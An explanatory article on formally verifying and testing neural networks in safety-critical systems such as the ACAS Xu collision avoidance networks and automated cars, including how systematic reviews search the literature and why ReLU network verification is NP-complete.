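# Verification and Testing of Neural Networks in Autonomous Vehicles and Other Safety-Critical Systems

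## What is being verified and tested

A neural network is a mathematical function whose parameters come from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers use these networks in automated cars to find pedestrians in camera images, in drones to steer around obstacles, and in prototype avionics to choose turns that keep two aircraft apart. A mistake in any of these uses can kill someone. Engineers can trace each piece of ordinary safety-critical code back to a requirement, but they can't do the same with a network's parameters, because each number means little by itself. A separate field has therefore developed around verification and testing. Verification tries to prove mathematically that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing runs the network, or the whole vehicle, on chosen cases and judges the results.

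### Networks and their place in a vehicle

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector of biases $b_i$, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

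$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$$

Here $z_0$ is the input, and training sets the weights and biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU. A network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Networks for camera images often use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the image. This is also multiplication and addition.

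An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task under stated conditions. Its software usually has four jobs. Perception turns camera, radar or lidar data into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A neural network can do any one of these jobs, or a single end-to-end model can map sensor data straight to a path or to the controls. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe such a system's decision-making as almost a black box. When the jobs are split into separate modules, engineers can write requirements for the interfaces between them, such as the list of objects. An end-to-end model has fewer of these interfaces.

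The automated car is the hardest case, since even one colour image of a million pixels contains three million numbers. A small drone that flies between trees has a simpler task. Its network may receive a camera image or only a few distance readings, and it outputs a direction or a speed. Researchers can also tolerate the drone crashing. The example that verification researchers know best comes from aviation and doesn't use a camera.

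### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and built a lookup table with a score for every possible advisory in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being thinned by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB, while older certified avionics hardware would need a table under about 120 MB.

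So they trained a network to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 MB, but a single large network needed fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Only one of the 45 runs at any moment. Each takes five inputs:

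- the distance $\rho$ between the own aircraft and the intruder
- the angle $\theta$ to the intruder, relative to the own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, relative to the own heading
- the own speed $v_{\mathrm{own}}$
- the intruder's speed $v_{\mathrm{int}}$

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The prototype networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used for their verification experiments have 300 ReLU units each, in six layers. (In those networks the lowest score wins. Julian and colleagues use the opposite convention, which is an easy way to get confused when reading both papers.)

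### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a network or system must do for every input or situation in a stated set. For a network $f$, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication between two sets:

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the inputs that the property covers, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output is not in $\mathcal{Y}$. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses this form, with a pair of logical conditions in place of the two sets.

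The absolute-value network above satisfies the property "for every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the output is at most 1.5". Testing a thousand inputs would show no output above 1 but would leave infinitely many inputs unchecked, and a verifier has to cover those too. One quick method is to bound each unit separately. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units being positive at once, which never happens. Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ fixes this. On each side of zero, one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the property holds.

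A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven really holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Separate bounds are sound but incomplete, since they sometimes end in "unknown". Case-splitting is both sound and complete. Liu and colleagues also require that a complete method report a violation only when the property really is violated. A tool that reported a violation here because 2 exceeds 1.5 would not meet this requirement.

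Verification and testing are closely related because both look for a counterexample. In the annual competition between verification tools, the file for a property describes its counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Once a counterexample is found, it hardly matters which method found it. One counterexample that Katz and colleagues found by verification confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed.

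The methods differ in what they establish when they find no counterexample. If a sound verifier finishes and reports that none exists, that is a proof for the whole set $\mathcal{X}$. A million tests without a failure are not a proof, because a failure may lie between two of the tested points. Katz and colleagues make this argument about an earlier certification exercise that ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. Falsification is a directed search for a counterexample. For instance, a falsifier might keep changing the intruder's starting position in whatever direction brings the aircraft closer together. Falsification often finds failures that random tests miss, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

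Testing also needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a result is right or wrong. ACAS Xu is unusual in having an obvious one, the original table. When Julian and colleagues compared their single large network with the table at every grid point, the two picked different advisories in 2.02% of cases. The table is an imperfect oracle, though, and disagreeing with it is not necessarily dangerous. In one simulated encounter, the final networks turned the aircraft the other way from the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the rates of near collision were about equal, at 1.45 per 10,000 for the networks and 1.47 for the table. No such table exists for a car. Testers can easily tell whether the car hit something, but judging whether it drove sensibly is harder.

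### Local robustness and safety properties

Much of the verification literature concerns a single kind of property. Local robustness requires that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance $\delta$ of a given input $x_0$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decision}(x) = \mathrm{decision}(x_0)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input number, so for an image the formula allows every pixel to change by up to $\delta$ at once. Anyone can write this property for any classifier without knowing what the inputs mean, which explains much of its popularity. The property does not require the decision to be correct, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can still satisfy it.

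One also cannot simply extend robustness from the neighbourhood of $x_0$ to all inputs. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out that robustness over the entire input domain makes no sense for a network that outputs categories. The output must change from "turn left" to "turn right" somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

Some requirements describe a physical situation, such as "if the intruder is far away, do not advise a sharp turn". Katz and colleagues specify a property of this sort for one of the 45 networks. It applies whenever the intruder is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away (roughly 11 to 18.5 km), lies well to the left or behind, and flies in nearly the opposite direction, with both aircraft's speeds inside given ranges. The network must then give "clear of conflict" the best score, which rules out any turn,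 sharp or weak. The property covers a large region of physical situations, whereas local robustness covers a small box around one point. It also states which answer is correct, which requires knowledge of aviation. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call such properties domain-specific and note that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the original ACAS Xu set.

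### Why perception resists specification

Those engineers had the advantage that every input to ACAS Xu is a quantity with a physical meaning. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), which proposes writing specifications with the help of simulators, shows what happens when inputs lack such meaning. It splits "do not run over pedestrians" into two requirements, that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all those it has detected. The second looks manageable because positions and speeds can serve as inputs, much as in ACAS Xu.

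For the first, $\mathcal{X}$ would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle. No known formula separates these images from all other arrays of pixel values, most of which are noise. The output condition is also hard to write, because it must refer to where the people are in each image. A formula that could extract this from the pixels without error would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which engineers do not have.

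*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same obstacle in terms of logic, explaining that a specification language needs a vocabulary of objects and relations, which a pixel array does not supply. This is part of why most work checks local robustness. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that researchers largely fall back on robustness or output bounds because neither requires them to characterise a set of images.

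There are partial ways around the problem, and each replaces "all images of pedestrians" with something a computer can handle. The most common, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is to treat the small regions around the training images as if together they made up the set of realistic inputs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues bring the simulator into the property. If $g$ is a simulator that draws an image from a list of settings $s$ (where the pedestrians stand, what the weather is), the requirement $\Phi$ can refer to the settings:

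$$\forall s \in \mathcal{S}: \; \Phi\big(s, f(g(s))\big)$$

A proof based on simulated images covers only what the simulator can draw. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs and uses it in place of a definition, so verification can miss a failure whenever the second network misses the sign. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states properties of a steering network over regions of a latent space, a learned code for images, instead of over pixels. Tools can check all of these properties, but how far the results apply to real objects such as pedestrians depends on how well the simulator, second network or latent space represents them.

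### From the network to the vehicle

Another approach is to specify the behaviour of the vehicle instead of the perception network, as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends. The paper finds no clear specification for a module that tells humans from other objects, whereas "the car keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving" is straightforward to write. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, takes the same approach.

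A more basic reason to look at the whole vehicle is that a network can satisfy its property while the vehicle crashes. One ACAS Xu property covers an intruder that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. In this situation, "clear of conflict" must not be the best-scoring output. In the formal version by Katz and colleagues, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Suppose a proof shows that the network always outputs a turn here. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by under 3 degrees and moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation below 500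 feet once vertical separation is gone. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision therefore happens even though the network satisfies the property.

Safety depends on whether earlier advisories ever let the aircraft get into that position. Checking this requires studying the closed loop, which is the network together with the vehicle and surroundings whose later states its outputs affect. In ACAS Xu, an advisory changes the heading, which changes the inputs one second later, and it also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. Bak and Tran therefore define safety as a property of paths, requiring that no path start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and end in a near mid-air collision. A network can also make an error that doesn't affect the vehicle's behavior. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in one video frame and find her in the next,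 leaving the braking unchanged.

Perception remains a problem when the whole closed loop is verified. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) distinguishes controllers that receive estimated positions and speeds, whose networks tend to be small and relatively easy to verify, from vision-based systems. ACAS Xu is an example of the first kind, and a drone that steers by camera is an example of the second. A closed-loop proof for the drone must still describe which image the camera would record at each position. Seshia and colleagues note that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that a model of the surroundings should contain. A model that allows too much behaviour is also unhelpful, because it produces too many failures that could never occur.

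Engineers keep the task finite by limiting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. ACAS Xu has a rough counterpart in the input ranges of its networks, such as 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed. Within the ODD, engineers define scenarios. A scenario describes a situation and how it develops, with parameters that a test can vary. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the parameters are her walking speed, the car's speed and the distance between them when she appears. A property of the closed loop might require the car to stay at least a metre away from her for every combination of these values in a given range. A counterexample is a combination in that range for which the car comes closer.

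## Search terms and databases for finding the studies, and what they miss

Research on these problems comes from several communities that publish in different places and use different terms. A researcher who bounds a network's outputs may write "reachability analysis", while one who makes simulated pedestrians step in front of a car writes "critical scenario generation". A database query for one phrase will mostly miss papers that use the other. Readers who want an overview often start with a systematic review, which collects studies using a documented procedure that others can repeat. The original studies it selects and analyses are called its primary studies. How much of the field a review covers depends on how it searches databases of papers.

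### How a systematic review finds its studies

Reviewers first break their question into concepts, such as the technology, the activity and the setting. They list synonyms for each concept, join the synonyms with OR, and join the resulting groups with AND:

```
("neural network*" OR "deep learning")
AND (verification OR testing)
AND ("autonomous vehicle*" OR drone*)
```

Quotation marks keep a phrase together, and an asterisk stands for any ending. The database usually searches each record's title, abstract and keywords. Adding a synonym to a group can only increase the number of results. Each extra group joined with AND can only remove records, so a paper that matches two groups but has no word from the third won't appear.

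After running the search string in several databases and removing duplicates, the reviewers apply inclusion and exclusion rules, such as requiring that a paper be in English and propose a test method. They screen titles first, then abstracts and full texts. In many reviews, they then check the reference lists of the selected papers (backward snowballing) and look for later papers that cite them (forward snowballing).

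Two numbers describe how well a search worked. If $F$ is the set of records it returned and $R$ is the set of all relevant studies in existence, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}$$

If a search returns 1,000 records, 30 of them relevant, and 60 relevant studies exist, its precision is 3% and its recall is 50%. Reviewers know the precision once they have finished screening. They can't calculate recall directly because nobody has a complete list of the relevant studies, so they estimate it by checking whether the search returned relevant papers that they had found some other way. Low precision adds reading time, but low recall is more serious because the results don't show which papers are missing.

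### Zhang and Li's search

Zhang and Li describe theirs as the first systematic literature review on testing and verifying neural-network control software. They printed their string and their count at every stage, so a reader can check where papers dropped out. (The journal version, Zhang and Li (2020), has the same counts.) They built the string from four groups:

- Population, the application area. It has general terms such as "cyber-physical system*" and "smart grid", seven terms for cars, among them "self-driving car*" and "autonomous vehicle*", and two for aircraft: "unmanned aerial vehicles" and "aircraft collision avoidance system*".
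- Intervention, the method: verification, test, assurance or "risk assessment".
- Outcome, the aim: safety or "functional safety".
- Context, the kind of software: "deep learning", "deep neural networks", "autonomous decision" or "autonomous agent*".

"Functional safety" adds nothing to the search, because every record that contains it also contains "safety". The context group has no plain "neural network", so the search misses an abstract that mentions only a "convolutional neural network" unless it contains another context term. The printed string also differs from the authors' own lists of terms for the four groups, so anyone repeating the search has to decide which version to trust. The lists include "testing", "analysis" and "certification", which the string lacks, but omit the string's two aircraft terms.

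Zhang and Li used the string to search Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Compendex, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink and Web of Science for papers published from January 2011 to November 2018. The search returned 1,046 records, or 950 without duplicates. They screened these by title and keywords, which left 254, then by abstract, which left 105, and then by introduction and conclusion, which left 27. Snowballing, mostly backward, added 56 papers, for a total of 83.

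The search string returned 950 unique records, of which 27 (2.8%) were included. Those 27 make up only 33% of the final 83 papers. This 33% is an estimate of the string's recall, and it is probably too high because it leaves out any relevant papers that snowballing also missed.

The population group probably explains much of this. Zhang and Li classified 59 of the 83 papers as general, meaning they had no particular application. Of the rest, 13 were about cars, five about autonomous aircraft, five about robots and one about health care. But the search string required every record to name an application or at least a "cyber-physical system". Some general papers match because their abstracts mention self-driving cars as motivation, but the string misses papers that present a method for any network and name no application.

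The search may also have missed papers because of the databases it used. Of the 83 papers, 25 were preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and none of the six databases is a preprint archive. But even if all 25 came from snowballing, the lack of a preprint archive wouldn't explain why the search missed the other 31 of the 56 added papers. Only four of the 83 were journal articles, while 48 were conference papers, so a search restricted to journals would have missed nearly all of the 83.

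### Testing the string on *Reluplex*

The 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues is a fair test of the string. It verifies networks designed for aircraft, and it falls within the review's dates. Comparing its title and abstract with the four groups by hand gives this result:

| Group | Closest wording in the title or abstract | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "deep neural networks" | Yes |
| Intervention | "verification procedure" | Yes |
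| Outcome | "safety-critical systems" | Yes, if the database treats the hyphen as a space |
| Population | "airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft" | No |

The population group has "aircraft collision avoidance system*" where the abstract has "airborne", and "unmanned aerial vehicles" where the abstract has "unmanned aircraft". The phrase "autonomous vehicles" appears only in the paper's introduction, which a search of titles, abstracts and keywords does not cover. Because AND requires a match in all four groups, the search misses the paper unless the database's indexers added a matching keyword.

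The search string does match the title of *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian and colleagues. The two papers share an author and cover the same 45 networks, but a single word gives them different search results. The intervention terms also nearly failed to match, because the other paper's title has "Verifying", which does not match "verification", and the noun occurs only once in its abstract.

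### What later searches caught and missed

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) argue in *Safely Entering the Deep* that snowballing, which follows citations instead of relying on a search string, suits new topics whose terminology still varies. They picked 14 varied start papers through Google Scholar and followed citations in both directions for five rounds, which brought the total to 64 papers. Of these, 19 had no specific domain. They also found 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. Zhang and Li's search excluded all 29 because it covered only papers from 2011 onward.

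Snowballing can't cross between groups of researchers who don't cite each other. Borg and colleagues warn of such cliques, and their paper contains an example. Their five rounds of snowballing never reached some related work that project members or peer reviewers had pointed out, which they discuss separately. This work includes the paper by Seshia and colleagues on verified artificial intelligence, one of the main statements of the specification problem.

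Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz put more work into checking their search string for *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022) than the other reviewers here. They based the first version on 26 papers that experts had chosen. They then compared its results with earlier reviews and asked 65 specialists for comments; eight replied in detail. The first version returned 3,030 records and the revised one another 7,679. From these 10,709 records (their abstract gives 10,735), they kept 195.

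During the revision they deleted "neural networks", "deep learning", "machine learning" and "robustness", because these terms had led to no included papers. This is at least partly because their rules exclude studies that only test a unit in isolation. Most proofs about a single network are studies of that kind, so their absence from the 195 included papers doesn't show that such proofs are rare or that neural networks hardly matter in robot testing.

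A string can also be too narrow by construction. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, looked for work on hazards that arise when a driving system does what its designers built it to do but its sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. Their string requires the name of that concept or of its standard, ISO 21448, together with both "automated driving" and "Automated Driving System (ADS)". Any record with the longer phrase already contains the shorter one, so the shorter one does no work. A paper on "autonomous vehicles" that uses neither phrase fails, and so does a study of how fog blinds a pedestrian detector if its authors never mention the standard. The search gave 1,014 results, 239 of them duplicates. Later steps left 550, 204 and 96 records and finally 51 papers. (The last step is off by one, since the authors report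 removing 44 of the 96.)

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, deliberately used broad search terms. They looked for further terms in 228 papers from a trial search of Scopus. Their final string combines ten names for generative models, eight words for testing (including "analys*" and "generat*") and eight for self-driving vehicles. On 7 April 2025 it returned 8,906 records from Scopus, IEEE Xplore, ACM and arXiv. Filtering by language and publication type and removing duplicates left 6,355. Screening reduced these to 61, and full reading to 47.

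Snowballing then added 42 papers. The authors also sent their draft to 81 people, each a first or corresponding author on an included paper. Eighteen answered, and their suggestions added two papers, for a total of 91. Even with broad wording, the database search supplied only 52% of the final set.

The fields a database searches can matter as much as the search terms. For *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) searched full texts in IEEE Xplore and all fields in ACM, and also used Google Scholar. They got 20,764 results, or 19,841 by their count after removing duplicates. They then kept only papers with a formal-methods word, an autonomy word and a platform word in the title, abstract or keywords. That left 428 papers, about 2%. Searching only those fields from the start would have returned roughly the same papers. The final review included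 181 papers, 31 of which apply formal methods to a learned component.

Databases also limit what researchers can search. Azaiez and colleagues had to shorten their search string for Google Scholar, which caps query length and shows only about 30 words of each abstract. They left out Scopus, saying it lacked features such as Boolean search terms, although Zhang and Li's string is written in Scopus's own syntax. Song and colleagues dropped ScienceDirect from their generative AI survey, as it allowed no wildcards and at most eight AND or OR operators.

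The most recent search, in *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), covers end-to-end driving systems. Practitioners at a car maker chose its two questions: how the end-to-end design changes testing, and how to argue that testing is complete. This was a rapid review, which aims to find the most useful papers quickly rather than all of them. Keywords close to the practitioners' wording found little, so the authors broadened them. For the first question, they then found 1,230 unique records and selected 16 papers, all about generating critical scenarios. For the second, they found 159 records and selected one paper.

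Finding only that one paper is weak evidence that nobody works on completeness. The search used the words "completeness", "adequacy" and "coverage", but a relevant paper may instead use "sufficient evidence" or "safety case". The counts also varied widely between databases. For the completeness question, ACM returned 104 records and Scopus returned three, probably because they search different fields by default.

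The table compares the searches. The share kept is the number of papers chosen from the database results divided by the number of unique records, so it roughly measures precision.

| Review | Concepts in the search | Databases | Publication dates | Unique records and papers kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | deep networks, verification or test, safety, named application | Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Compendex, ACM, SpringerLink, Web of Science | January 2011 to November 2018 | 950 → 27, plus 56 by snowballing | 2.8% |
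| Borg and colleagues | no string; 14 start papers | Google Scholar for the start papers | mostly 2002–2007 and 2013–2016 | 64, including the start papers | – |
| Araujo and colleagues | robots or autonomous systems, testing or verification | Google Scholar, ACM, IEEE | 2008–2018, then 2014–2019 | 10,709 → 195 | 1.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | safety of the intended functionality, automated driving system | ACM, IEEE Xplore, Dimensions, arXiv, SAE Mobilus, Springer | 2018–2023 | 775 → 51 | 6.6% |
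| Song and colleagues (generative AI) | generative models, testing, self-driving | Scopus, IEEE Xplore, ACM, arXiv | up to April 2025 | 6,355 → 47, plus 44 by snowballing and from authors | 0.7% |
| Azaiez and colleagues | formal methods, autonomy, robot or vehicle | IEEE Xplore, ACM, Google Scholar | 2007–2024 | 19,841 → 181 | 0.9% |
| Song and colleagues (end-to-end driving) | end-to-end, driving, verification or test | IEEE Xplore, ACM, Scopus, arXiv | 2016–2026 | 1,389 → 17 | 1.2% |

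The narrowest string has the best precision, as one would expect, and that tells us nothing about its recall.

### Building a current search string

The failures above suggest using two queries instead of one long one. A single string that requires terms for a network, a method and a vehicle misses the general papers about neural networks. It also misses many papers about vehicles, because someone who tests a whole car in a simulator may treat its software as a black box and not mention a neural network in the abstract.

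The first query has terms for neural networks but none for vehicles. Its technology group includes "neural network*", without "deep", and "learning-enabled", because some authors call any trained part of a system a "learning-enabled component".

Terms for the method group are harder to choose. The wildcard `verif*` matches both "verification" and "verifying", but also every abstract in which researchers "verify the effectiveness" of a new image classifier. The phrase "formal verification" is precise but misses *Reluplex*, whose abstract uses "formal guarantees" and "verifying properties". A reasonable compromise is a proximity operator, such as `verif* W/5 network*` in Scopus, which finds the two words within five words of each other, in either order. That is wide enough to match the title *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, which has four words between the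 two.

This group of search terms should also include the names of particular methods and properties: "reachability", "falsification", "robustness certification" and its variant "certified robustness". For tests of the network itself, it should include "neuron coverage" and "metamorphic test*". Adding "ACAS Xu" and "collision avoidance system*" finds papers on the standard aviation example whose titles contain none of the method terms, such as those by Bak and Tran and by Julian and colleagues.

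```
TITLE-ABS-KEY(
  ("neural network*" OR "deep learning" OR "learning-enabled")
  AND
  ((verif* W/5 network*) OR (verif* W/5 controller*)
   OR "formal guarantee*" OR reachability OR "reachable set*"
   OR falsification OR "robustness certification"
   OR "certified robustness" OR "neuron coverage"
   OR "metamorphic test*" OR "ACAS Xu"
   OR "collision avoidance system*"))
```

The second query covers vehicles and omits terms for neural networks. Its vehicle group needs the most variants, because authors write "automated" or "autonomous", "self-driving" or "driverless", and "unmanned" or, in some newer papers, "uncrewed". The method group also needs synonyms. Song and colleagues found that papers on end-to-end driving call their test scenarios safety-critical, adversarial, risky or failure scenarios, though their aims are much the same.

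```
TITLE-ABS-KEY(
  ("automated driving" OR "autonomous driving"
   OR "automated vehicle*" OR "autonomous vehicle*"
   OR "self-driving" OR driverless OR drone* OR UAV*
   OR "unmanned aerial" OR "unmanned aircraft"
   OR "uncrewed aerial" OR "uncrewed aircraft")
  AND
  ("scenario generation" OR "scenario-based test*"
   OR "critical scenario*" OR "adversarial scenario*"
   OR "risky scenario*" OR "failure scenario*"
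   OR "simulation-based test*" OR falsification
   OR "safety validation" OR "runtime verification"
   OR "safety of the intended functionality" OR "ISO 21448"))
```

Reviewers then have to check during screening whether each system contains a neural network. They need to test both queries before committing to read the results, and they may have to drop a term that returns thousands of irrelevant records.

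Neither query is much use without a preprint archive. In the generative AI survey, 28 of the 91 papers were preprints, and 39 of the 63 peer-reviewed ones had first appeared as preprints. A sensible set of databases is therefore Scopus for breadth, IEEE Xplore and ACM for conference papers, and arXiv for recent work. SAE Mobilus, which Patel and colleagues used, adds papers from the vehicle industry. Each database needs its own version of the search string because proximity operators and wildcards differ.

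### Checking the string against known papers

The check needs a set of papers known to belong in the results. Earlier reviews are a convenient source because they list their primary studies. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) names about ten earlier surveys of how to test driving systems. It leaves out end-to-end systems, so papers on those have to come from elsewhere, such as the 17 in the 2026 rapid review. The set should include every kind of study the reader cares about, since thirty papers on network proofs couldn't be used to check the vehicle query.

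It helps to split the set in two and use one half to improve the string. The procedure for each paper is short:

1. Look up its title in the database. If the record isn't there, the database is at fault, and no change of wording will help.
2. Run the string combined with the title. If nothing comes back, compare the abstract with each group, as in the *Reluplex* test, and find the group that failed.
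3. Add the missing variant and note how many extra records it brings in.

The other half gives a fairer estimate of recall, because nobody has adjusted the string to fit it. If the string finds 27 of 30 such papers, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. Even this estimate is likely to be too high, because known papers tend to be much cited and to use standard vocabulary, while a search often misses papers that use other terms. Snowballing from the final selection is therefore worth doing even when the string passes.

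### Zhang and Li's five themes, and the years since 2018

Four of Zhang and Li's 83 papers contained only high-level ideas. The authors assigned each of the other 79 to one of five themes, according to its main contribution:

- Interpretability, with 31 papers. Nineteen explain how a network reached a particular decision, and the rest describe its internal logic or visualise its layers.
- Robustness, with 17. Most study or detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly in order to mislead the network.
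- Safety properties, with 13. This theme contains the formal proofs, and also simulation studies of ACAS Xu.
- Resilience to failures, with 11. These papers deal with hardware and software faults, such as errors that radiation causes in a chip.
- Test completeness, with seven. They measure how many of a network's units, or how many driving situations, a set of tests has covered.

By this count, the largest theme yields neither proofs nor counterexamples. A picture of the pixels that most influenced a steering decision may help an engineer find a fault, but it does not prove that the car stays in its lane. Only 26 of the 83 papers evaluated their method in a real-world setting, while 51 used experiments or simulation and six proposed a solution without an empirical evaluation.

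Zhang and Li also compared the papers with nine properties from IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general standard for functional safety. Correctness, completeness, fault tolerance and freedom from intrinsic faults had received the most attention, and repeatability very little. None of the 83 papers focused on common cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, two pedestrian detectors trained on the same images might both miss the same person. Because the search had limited recall, this finding is more reliable for these papers than for the whole field.

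The field was also young at the cut-off of November 2018, with 68 of the 83 papers having appeared since 2016. Because of that cut-off, the review misses the annual competition between verification tools, which reached its seventh edition in 2026, and the 2022 closed-loop analysis in which Bak and Tran found the compressed ACAS Xu prototype unsafe. Azaiez and colleagues report a rising number of papers applying formal methods to learned components from 2018 onwards, though at most six in any year. Research on scenario generation has grown faster. In the generative AI survey, 77 of the 91 papers date from 2023 to 2025, and all sixteen scenario-generation papers in the 2026 review of end-to-end driving appeared in 2023 or later.

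## Mathematical proofs about a single network

A verifier can check infinitely many inputs without running the network on each one. A ReLU network divides a box of inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each. A linear function takes its largest value over a region at a corner, so one calculation can bound the output for every input in that region. However, a network can have too many regions to check one by one.

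A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how all the main methods work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The property is that $y$ is at most 1.2. A plot of the function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at $x=1$, so the property holds. Nobody can plot a network with five inputs, let alone three million, so a verifier has to prove such properties from the weights.

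### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. (At exactly zero the two cases agree.) Once a verifier assumes a case for every ReLU, the network becomes a single linear function on the inputs where those cases apply. The example has four combinations:

| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
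|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $x+1$ | 1 |
| active | active | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $1-x$ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | $x=-1$ only | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

No row exceeds 1.2, which proves the property for every real number in the range. In a bigger network, each row is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Computers solve each one quickly, but $n$ ReLUs give $2^n$ combinations, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network. Many of these are impossible, like the last row of the table, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

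### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

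The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing true or false for each letter. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then $1-x$ computes "not $x$", and one ReLU computes a clause with three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This equals 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values of its clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. Any input for which the sum reaches that number solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle quickly.

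There is a catch, which is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to force each input close to 0 or 1. It doesn't work, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out, because some values in between pass the check as well. They replaced it with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

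which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues had taken the input itself as the proposed solution, without showing that its digits stay short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange propose a case for each ReLU instead, which leaves a linear program to solve.

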